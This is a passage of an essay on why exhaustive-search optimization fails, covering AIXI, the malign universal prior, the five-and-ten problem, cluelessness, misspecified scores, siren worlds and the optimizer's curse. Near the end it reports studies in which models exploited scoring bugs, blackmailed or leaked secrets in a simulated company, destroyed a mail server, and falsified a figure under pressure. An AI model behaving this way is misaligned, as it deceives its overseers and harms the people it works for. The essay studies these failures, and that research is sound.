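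AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of the actions it avoids. Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe another exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible under any of these priors, but it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. That is tolerable in a world where the agent can always get back to where it was, but the family with the ageing father can't sell his house to see what happens and then undo the sale.

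More computing power would not help, because AIXI already does its calculations perfectly. It needs evidence about the actions it avoids, but its prior can lead it never to collect that evidence.

### When the sum has no answer

Leike and Hutter assume that rewards have an upper limit, but many people's values seem to have no such limit. For example, if every life saved matters as much as the one before, there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) examines agents that have an unbounded utility function and give some probability to every computable environment.

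A program *n* bits long might have a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. But one line of code can output an enormous number, such as a tower of a million tens, each the exponent of the one below. The largest number that a program of a given length can output grows faster than any computable function, so it grows faster than the probabilities shrink. De Blanc used this to construct infinitely many environments, all consistent with everything the agent has seen, in which utility multiplied by probability is at least 1. These products have no finite sum, so the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and the agent can't rank the policies. If outcomes can be unboundedly bad as well as unboundedly good, expected utility is always undefined.

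The proof also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and that for any given amount of utility, a program can find perceptions that guarantee at least that much. The second assumption holds for any computable utility function with no upper limit. De Blanc suggests dropping one of these assumptions, leaving out some of the computable environments, or limiting utility, which may be simplest. These changes alter the prior or the values, and someone has to choose between them. A limit on utility, for example, means that beyond some point saving another million lives adds almost nothing to the score.

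Even when the sum used to score each policy converges, there may be no best policy for the search to find. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function for which an agent should take a certain action eventually, but always does better by waiting one more step before taking it.

### The malign prior

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that the universal prior might be "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its programs would deliberately skew its predictions. Mark Xu explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years counts as simple. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit into a few bytes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough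 to specify a universe in which intelligent life evolves and where in that universe to read the program's output.

Suppose the inhabitants of such a universe want to influence other universes, and work out that someone elsewhere is about to make an important decision using this prior. They could simulate that person's world and output correct predictions up to the decision, then output whatever prediction would lead the person to do what the inhabitants want.

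Until that moment, their program predicts exactly as well as the one that simulates our universe, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. The program that simulates our universe must specify our laws of physics and where to find one observer's data in that universe. Their program must specify its own laws of physics, but its inhabitants are already looking for important decisions, so it may need fewer bits to locate the observer. If it is shorter overall, it has more weight.

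Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because the switch isn't written into the program. The inhabitants decide on it themselves. A single mistake could be enough if it came at the right moment, even though Solomonoff induction makes only a limited number of mistakes in total when it predicts a computable sequence.

Other objections are harder to answer. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that the prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program can't use it or simulate anybody who does, and would have to rely on approximations. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, says the argument also requires the other universe to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal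 of computing power to spare, and its inhabitants to care very much about influencing other universes. Wyeth used to reject the argument and now finds no obvious flaw in it, but still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

This argument is far more speculative than the theorems about bad priors and unbounded utility, and John Maxwell's warning about failures specific to one idealized algorithm fits it well. Still, the point that changed Wyeth's mind also applies to AIXI. Solomonoff induction leaves out the fact that it must be running on some computer in the world it is predicting. Data from a robot's sensors, rather than from the middle of a star, therefore count as improbable and in need of explanation, which favors hypotheses in which somebody put it there.

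### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but isn't in the game. To the player, the game is a function that turns each series of button presses into a result, so the player can search for the series with the best result. But a real machine is part of the world it acts on, so which action it takes is also a fact about the world, one the machine may be able to work out from its own program.

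If a machine can predict with certainty that it won't take an action, the usual formula for expected utility is undefined for that action. The formula uses the probability of each outcome given the action, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. Here, that is zero divided by zero.

A machine that uses logic instead of probability can still have this problem. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, and it knows that it gets whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

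This is less safe than it looks, because in standard logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Let S be the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0."

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find it, and since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the five.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the five and gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten.
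4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much just by reasoning about its own program.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So S does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five dollars.

More computing power makes this agent worse. If it stops searching early, it finds no proof and takes the ten by default, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five. It can't discover the error by searching longer, because S is true.

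Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly by making the ten the default. An agent that tries the shortest proofs first and acts on whatever it proves about the two bills would take the ten, because the straightforward proof is very short. But Slepnev, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, shows that this protection can easily fail. If the world runs a long calculation before paying out for the better action, the straightforward proof gets longer, while the misleading one doesn't need to include the calculation and can stay short.

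Another proposed fix is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. This avoids dividing by zero, but the agent can still make strange predictions about the actions it doesn't usually take. For example, an agent that always turns left may reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Since a damaged agent would do many other things wrong, it expects turning right to go badly and keeps turning left.

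The agent could instead try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If it faces the same choice often enough, it learns what the ten-dollar bill is worth. This largely works, but doing something once at random may have different consequences from doing it routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, or might let it pass, but wouldn't hire someone disposed to steal. An agent that learned about stealing from its random thefts would therefore misjudge the consequences of being a thief.

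Another option is to withhold the agent's source code from the proof-searcher, which then can't work out what the agent will do and so can't prove S. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that this restores AIXI's separation between the agent and the rest of the world.

People have no trouble taking the ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because nobody has a satisfactory general account of what "if I did *a*" means for an agent that can predict itself, not because they worry that intelligent machines will get it wrong. The barrier does no harm in most decisions, because the agent's choice affects the world only through its actions. It causes trouble when the world contains copies of the agent or others who can predict it. Sometimes no correct prediction exists. If a road crew reads every map of its unfinished road and then builds something different, every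 map will be wrong, however much computing went into it.

### Cluelessness

For people, the usual difficulty is that actions have far too many effects to foresee. James Lenman turned this into an objection to consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarizes the argument. Many actions affect, directly or indirectly, which people will exist. Those people's actions affect others in turn, for as long as there are people, so anyone can foresee only a tiny fraction of the consequences. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly, and we couldn't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. He obviously did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

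In *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves shows how a small act can have large effects. You stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does over a lifetime follows partly from your stopping. Those effects very likely matter more than the one safe crossing.

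Greaves points out that, by the mathematics of random walks, all these unknown effects should not be expected to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 further effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit, the average size of the total is about 80 units in either direction. With a million effects, it is about 800. A foreseeable benefit of one unit is tiny by comparison. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

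Even if you can't predict which act will turn out better, you may still be able to compare their expected values. Helping her could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. If you give the two possibilities in each such pair equal probability, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value between the two acts depends on the foreseeable benefit.

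This reply depends on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when your evidence favours none of them. Lenman objects that the principle is false, and its general form does lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, the probability that the cover is red is one half if you count two possibilities (red or not red), but one tenth if you count ten possible colours. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Medical researchers use some version of it when they begin with a flat prior about whether a drug works. The MIT notes add that a life doesn't lose value because other lives are also at stake. This seems right, and it answers the cases of the old lady and the dictator.

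Greaves thinks a different kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, is a real problem. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children's lives that the nets save. But saving those children probably also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight, and the effects of the population change could be larger than the benefit to the children. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a worse problem than she believes.

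One response is that a rational person must settle on some probabilities and act on them, and Greaves allows that this may be correct. She also explores the idea that the person should hold a set of probability functions, each reasonable given the evidence. If donating has the higher expected value under some of these functions and keeping the money does under others, neither act scores highest under all of them. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every function, so it permits both acts. A strict rule permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value under any function, so it permits neither.

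If the world is deterministic, a machine with unlimited computing power could trace the effects of the old lady's crossing, down to which particular children are born, provided it knew the exact position of every car, pedestrian and molecule at the start. Computing can't supply that information. Without it, the machine has to average over all the starting positions that fit its evidence. It would presumably find, as Greaves does with far less work, that the remote effects of helping and of walking past are spread out in almost the same way.

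It could do better with the bednets, because it could work out what each theory of population growth implies in far more detail than a charity evaluator can, and find implications that conflict with existing data. New data, such as birth rates in districts that received nets and in similar districts that didn't, would rule out more theories. If the remaining theories still implied different answers about whether the nets do more good than harm, the conclusion would depend on how probable each theory was to begin with. Even a perfect population forecast would not settle whether a world with more people is better.

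## Stating what counts as a good outcome

A searcher that can predict everything that would follow from each action still needs a scoring function, U, that agrees with true value, V. This agreement is the third premise of the exhaustive-search argument, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave an early warning about it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, checkers programs of the time could beat the people who wrote them, and Wiener expected similar machines to learn from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. He also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making a huge number of bottles nobody will buy.

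Wiener compared these machines to the magic in old stories that grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better give it the purpose they actually have in mind, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

### The outcome pump

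Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the outcome pump, which has no mind. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a chosen condition comes true, so its owner only experiences futures that meet the condition. The owner can also set a different reset probability for each outcome, which makes some outcomes more likely than others without requiring any of them.

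In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, but it can recognize her from a photograph, so you make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has an emergency regret button and makes any future in which you press it extremely unlikely. As you start to reach for the button, a burning beam falls on you.

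Whether the pump produces a rescue or an explosion depends on how strongly it favours distance from the centre of the building. Some readers have objected that it should usually produce a rescue, because firefighters get people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions do. The chance of ending up in a given future is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the probability that the pump doesn't reset it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that firefighters carry your mother to the pavement, 20 metres from the centre, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her 200 metres from it. If the pump requires only that she end up outside, the rescue is 30,000 times as likely as the explosion. But if every extra 20 metres makes a future ten times as likely to escape a reset, the explosion becomes about 33,000 times as likely as the rescue, because the extra 180 metres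 make it a billion times as likely to escape one.

Both wishes leave out that you want her alive. This omission does little harm under the weaker wish, because most ordinary ways of getting out of a building leave a person alive.

Searching through more options has a similar effect. Adding options can only raise the top score or leave it unchanged, and a new option can raise it by giving up something the score ignores. People making a wish don't notice this danger because they consider so few options themselves. Yudkowsky points out that someone helping your mother wouldn't even think of blowing up the building, so "get her out" sounds much safer than it is.

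### A score with a missing term

Suppose a town has twelve million pounds to divide among schools (x), roads (y) and clean water (z), and the true value of a budget is

V = ln x + ln y + ln z

With natural logarithms, doubling the money for a service always adds 0.69 to the total, and leaving a service with almost nothing makes the total very low. The best budget is an even split. But the town's scoring function omits water, so it is U = ln x + ln y. The table shows the results as the search divides the money into finer steps, always giving each service at least one step.

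| Budget | x | y | z | Score (U) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| Best score in whole units | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| Best score in steps of 0.01 | 6 | 5.99 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| Best score in steps of 0.0001 | 6 | 5.9999 | 0.0001 | 3.58 | −5.63 |

Making the steps ten times finer always lowers the true value to the town by about another 2.3, and that value has no lower limit. But the score can never exceed ln 36, or about 3.58, and refining the steps from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it by less than 0.002.

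The same score would at first help a town that began by spending 1 on schools, 1 on roads and 10 on water. Moving money out of water would raise true value from 2.30 to 4.16, and true value would start to fall only after the split became even. Officials who tested the score on the first few changes would have good reason to think it worked.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, getting more of one attribute requires accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The person gives a robot a score that covers fewer than L of the attributes and increases with each one it covers. The robot then raises this score as far as the resource limit allows.

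If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from one of them and use the freed resources to raise the score. This might not matter much if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem is that, for any level of utility *u*, however low, the robot will drive the person's utility down to *u* or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. This holds for any incomplete score and any method of optimization.

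The guarantee holds exactly when, for every *u*, the feasible states with a utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs can cause this. The town's budget meets the condition if we measure each service by the logarithm of its funding. The smallest step in the search then sets the minimum for water.

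The guarantee fails if a condition is missing. If the law requires at least one unit for water, the town can lose no more than 0.76, however fine the search. Compactness fails if, for example, you have two bank accounts that you can overdraw without limit or charge, and the score counts only the money in one of them. The search keeps moving money into that account, but you are no worse off, because a pound is worth the same in either. The other account can fall without limit, so the set of equally good states is unbounded and therefore not compact.

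The robot must also be free to change the things its score omits. If it could keep them all at their present levels, it could use a score that rose only when things really improved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the omitted things are many and unknown. They also show that a person can keep improving things by replacing the score as circumstances change, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast. The town would need to notice that water was getting scarce and add it to the score.

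A score can also go wrong by counting a means as an end. Someone who saves for a holiday, for example, may come to enjoy saving and never go. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states: a common state worth 0, a means worth −1, and an end worth a large amount, M. The score is correct except that it values the means at M/20. Suppose that M is 1,000 and the agent can reach the end only once in every hundred steps, because it spends a long time in the common state after each visit. Pursuing the end yields about 10 per step, but staying at the means appears to yield 50, so the agent stays there forever and actually gets −1 per step.

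### Writing down everything that matters

A designer could try to list everything that matters, as Yudkowsky does with the burning building. You want your mother alive, unhurt and not traumatized. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but you'd prefer that the dog lived too. You wouldn't accept the death of another person, though perhaps it would matter if that person were a murderer who had chosen to risk dying for her. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. He adds that since a brain is finite, some finite description must cover every judgment you would make, but it may be very long.

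*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no utility function could define what counts as a good outcome, because the mechanisms by which living things tell good from bad evolved at different times, respond to different contexts and are mostly implicit. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write such a function by hand, but it doesn't show that none exists, since context can be one of the inputs. Somebody would still have to decide which judgment the function's score should follow when the same outcome looks good in one context and bad in another.

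### Finding a diamond in the model

The difficulty remains even when the goal doesn't involve human values. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a goal that seems as clear as a goal can be. The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is one whose nucleus has six protons. Nobody knows how to write this program, even assuming such a computer.

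Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why by trying to adapt AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations. Suppose AIXI sees the world through a webcam, and one of its programs predicts the picture perfectly. We know the program's output represents the webcam's signal, but we don't know how the program represents the world inside, or whether it contains anything that corresponds to a carbon atom. No general rule takes an arbitrary program and returns the amount of diamond in the world it describes. If we instead rewarded AIXI for seeing diamonds, it would do best by taking control of the webcam and showing itself pictures of them.

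The designer might allow only programs that simulate a universe of atoms in a fixed format. Counting diamonds is then easy, because each carbon atom carries a label and a list of the atoms it is attached to. Suppose the designer lived in 1900 and made atoms the smallest things in the simulation. The machine will observe nuclear and quantum effects that no simple universe of this kind would produce. The simplest permitted explanation is that the machine is in a universe of indivisible atoms containing a gigantic computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The machine will try to increase the amount of diamond in that outer universe, where its model places the real carbon. It will ignore our diamonds because they aren't made of carbon by its definition.

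An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. If the agent's goal refers to things in an old ontology, adopting a better one may leave the goal undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis and proposes translating the goal automatically. The agent looks for maps in both directions between the states of its old and new models, so that it can use either model to reproduce the other's predictions.

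He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor first has four squares and is then replaced by one with five. The best pair of maps that his program found matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

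The method compares only the structure of the two models, which isn't always enough. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. Under the same maps, the new second square would be worth 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. Half credit for the middle square is reasonable if the agent wanted to be near the left-hand end, but if it wanted to reach a fire extinguisher that hung at the second square, the middle square is worth nothing. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Unlimited computing power would make it fast enough, but the maps would still not record why the agent wanted to be on that square.

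With more complicated values, translation can turn into a moral decision. A rule written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, is real carbon. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we have always cared about whole human minds and then learn that minds have parts, we must decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of those parts, and we could still disagree about that even if we knew every fact about the chimpanzee's brain.

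### Futures built to pass inspection

The searcher could avoid writing down values by showing people each possible future and letting them choose. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that this is very dangerous if the search is unrestricted.

Armstrong begins with a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its makers have confined it to designing future worlds and presenting them for inspection, each with a plan for bringing it about. It has to do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It designs what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but conceals terrible suffering. The world might seem strange and a little frightening at first, but it begins to make sense as the inspector studies it. They find support for things they had half believed about a good life, and an answer to each of their doubts. The suffering is hidden in a part of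 the world too complicated for any human to find it.

People judge such a world by their inspection criteria. These include their values, but also how they explore a world, which impressions they follow up, the statistics they use to summarize what they see, and any clever tests they invent to find out what is really happening. These criteria are much simpler than an entire future, so a future can contain horrors that they miss.

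A siren world is a possible future whether or not an evil AI designs it, so a search through all possible futures will find it.

Even if good worlds outnumber siren worlds, many of the worlds that pass inspection may be worse than they look. Armstrong accepts that good worlds might be more numerous, because a siren world needs both its horrors and the means of hiding them, which makes it more complicated than a world that is simply good. But the search will also find marketing worlds, which have no hidden evil but are shaped to impress the inspector. People in a marketing world might spend nearly all their time announcing their happiness in case somebody is watching, which people in a good world don't do. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the higher score on some measure of how well a world is going. One looks after happy, independent people without coercing them, while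 the other has puppets that will do anything and appear to feel anything. The one with puppets has the advantage whatever the measure. Adding an automatic check before the human inspection doesn't help, because the search then favours worlds that pass both.

Armstrong therefore recommends searching less. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 10^102 worlds would contain about a hundred acceptable ones, with about one chance in 10^18 of including a siren or marketing world. A sample of 10^130 would contain about ten billion siren and marketing worlds, and one of them would score highest. But Armstrong thinks a thousand random worlds would probably include nothing good, and guesses that it would take at least a trillion. He also suggests considering only the futures that follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, about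 33 million in all. This would be safe only if none of the decisions was to switch on an AI that itself tried to pass the inspection. Another option is to pick at random from the worlds that seem acceptable, a form of satisficing, or settling for good enough.

A commenter objected that the argument skips a step. The best-looking world probably isn't the best world, but that doesn't make it worse than a typical acceptable one. If looks and true value are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the best-looking world is on average as good as one picked at random. It should be better than that, since people chose the criteria to track what they value. The commenter also noted that Armstrong's 25 decisions benefit somewhat from human values, because people try to bring about futures they like.

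The objection is correct, and Armstrong must also assume that making an outcome look extremely good makes it worse. His puppets make this plausible, because people who are free to grumble will lower their world's score. In the town's budget, the money that raises the score is taken from clean water. But the assumption may not hold for every set of criteria, so the argument establishes a serious danger but not a certainty. Giving the inspectors an idealized form of deliberation would change the criteria and need its own defence.

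### Knowing what someone meant

A machine clever enough to predict the future would also predict that you wouldn't want the building to explode, so many people find these stories silly. But in the expected-utility rule, that prediction comes from the world model, P, and the choice also depends on the scoring function, U. The machine can predict your horror in detail and still choose the explosion if U counts only your mother's distance from the building. Similarly, people know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stresses that his essay is about how much a machine's goals must include, not about what a superintelligence could understand.

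To fix this, we could make the score depend on what you meant. The regret button was a crude attempt at this, but the pump produced an outcome in which you couldn't press it. A better version has to locate you and your intentions in the machine's world model. This is the diamond problem again, except that the target is much less clearly defined. A machine that asks its programmers whenever it is unsure has the same problem, because it must first be able to recognize a programmer.

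Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, answers that language models have already made much of this easier. He agrees that understanding values isn't the same as caring about them, but he identifies something in between, a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. Understanding alone doesn't provide this, because a machine might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent. People could get such judgments from GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and Barnett thought it was on course to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He concluded that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had overestimated how hard it would be to specify such a function.

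This seems right for ordinary outcomes. If you could have a current language model score each future for the outcome pump, it would give the explosion a terrible score, and your mother would probably be all right. But an exhaustive search needs a function that is right about every future on the list, including those that a flawed function would score highly by mistake. The inspectors in Armstrong's argument are about as good as a person at judging outcomes. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgment, and he has a good case if the machine chooses among ordinary plans, but unrestricted search requires better judgment than that.

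The other part of the problem is whether a model acts on what it knows. Developers train a language model on an objective, rather than giving it a complete scoring function for its actions, and hope it will behave as they intended. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no formal objective can in practice capture everything developers intend, and that a trained model won't fully satisfy even the objective it was trained on. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, training may stop too early, and the data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet. Unlimited computing power could remove the first two limits, but the data would still be a sample.

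Some models act against intentions that they can describe. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave several developers' models automatically scored tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that some got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When METR asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them. Telling a model what is wanted doesn't always help. In a test described in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate of cheating rose from 80% with the original instructions to 95% with an added request to use only methods that the designer probably intended.

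Similar things happen outside scored tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that let models send emails and read confidential information at a fictional company. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, although they did well on ordinary tests of moral judgment. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent destroyed its own mail server while trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change a password instead. This case is less clear because the agent apparently did not foresee that its owner would also lose the use of the server.

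The most direct comparison of judgment and action comes from small models. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used two versions of each of 248 scenarios, one asking the model which option somebody else should choose and the other putting the model in that person's position. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is under 30, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on the bonus. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

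In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, this model usually took an action it had judged wrong. It did so less often without the pressure. Part of this gap between judgment and action may come from the format, since the model could reason before judging but had to choose its action with a single letter. Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought its choices closer to its judgments.

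Training made a large difference. Two of the models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, started from the same weights but were then trained differently. Meta's model often acted against its own judgment, but the test detected no such gap in Tulu 3 or in two unrelated models. This fits with *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), which found that a model's grasp of moral content forms early, while it learns to predict text, and that its mechanism for refusing requests forms later and uses only part of that knowledge. So Barnett is right that models gain moral knowledge fairly easily from human writing, but whether that knowledge guides a model's actions depends on later training.

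Reblitz-Richardson also tested scenarios in which a written rule required approval before acting, and following it would harm someone who wasn't present. OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were more likely to follow the rule and leave that person unprotected when they reasoned first.

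## The optimizer's curse: why the top-scoring option disappoints

The fourth premise of the exhaustive-search argument is that the option with the top score is the best action. This can fail even for people who care only about outcomes, because outside games a score is nearly always an estimate. An estimate is unbiased if it may be too high or too low but is right on average. Even when all the estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest score will on average be worse than its score.

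Suppose a school tries three reading programmes, each in one class, and the programmes are equally good. One class has a quiet room, and another loses two weeks to flu. The school adopts the programme with the best results, and the following year its results are probably lower. The school measured the results correctly, but luck helped decide which programme came out on top, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next year.

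In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect and proved that it is general. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) has a short version of the proof. Let μᵢ be the true value of option *i*, and Vᵢ its estimate. Let *k* be the option with the highest estimate, and *m* the option with the highest true value.

1. Since *k* has the highest estimate, Vₖ ≥ Vₘ. Therefore μₖ − Vₖ ≤ μₖ − Vₘ.
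2. Since *m* is the best option, μₘ ≥ μₖ. Therefore μₖ − Vₘ ≤ μₘ − Vₘ.
3. The estimates are unbiased, and luck in the estimates has no effect on which option is really the best, so μₘ − Vₘ is zero on average.

So μₖ − Vₖ, the true value of the chosen option minus its estimate, is zero or less on average. The average is below zero if there is any chance that another option gets a higher estimate than the best one. The proof makes no assumptions about the shape of the errors or their independence.

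The winner's curse affects a bidder who wins an auction by overestimating one item more than its rivals do. The economist Richard Thaler (1988) illustrates it with companies bidding for the same oil rights. The optimizer's curse instead affects a single decision-maker who estimates the value of many options.

### Disappointment and harm

The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. On average, the top estimate is too high by 0.85 with three options, about 2 with thirty, and about 3.2 with a thousand. The figure for thirty comes from a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

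Smith and Winkler also simulated three options that differ in true value. A mistake in the simulation made most of the published disappointments too low, and their 2007 correction gives these figures:

| Gap in true value between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
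| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, which is also when it makes no difference which one you pick. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish disappointment from regret in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how companies choose between versions of a product after an experiment. They define regret as the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. A company that picks the best option therefore has no regret, even if it badly overestimated that option's value. In their simulations, picking the version with the best measured average, without any correction, was a good way to keep regret low.

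In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. He focuses on plans that contain many separate choices. Suppose a hospital chooses between two equally good treatments in each of 100 wards, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1. In each ward, the treatment that looks better is overestimated by 0.56 on average. These overestimates add up, so the whole plan looks about 56 units better than it is, even though none of the chosen treatments is worse than its alternative.

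More search can therefore bring more disappointment and still be worthwhile. Suppose that true values and estimation errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top option of thirty has an estimate of about 2.9 and is worth about 1.4, while the top option of a thousand has an estimate of about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. Because true values and errors vary by the same amount, on average half of a high estimate is error. Someone choosing from these options should search all thousand and expect the top one to be worth about half its estimate.

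### Options with larger errors

In that example, every estimate was equally reliable. Now suppose a firm is choosing among ten projects, and its estimates of their value are all unbiased. Five projects are familiar. Each is worth 10, and the errors in the firm's estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are speculative. Each would lose the firm 20, but the firm knows so little about them that the errors have a standard deviation of 100.

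The highest estimate among the familiar projects will be around 12. A speculative project beats that if its error is above +32, which has a probability of about 37%. The chance that all five speculative projects fall short is 0.63⁵, or about 10%, so the firm picks a speculative project roughly nine times in ten. On average, the winning estimate is about 99 and the chosen project is worth about −17.

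If the firm had looked only at the familiar projects, it would have gained 10 every time. Adding one speculative project lowers the average gain to about −1, and each additional one lowers it further. The curse produces bad decisions here, so Gelman's description doesn't fit.

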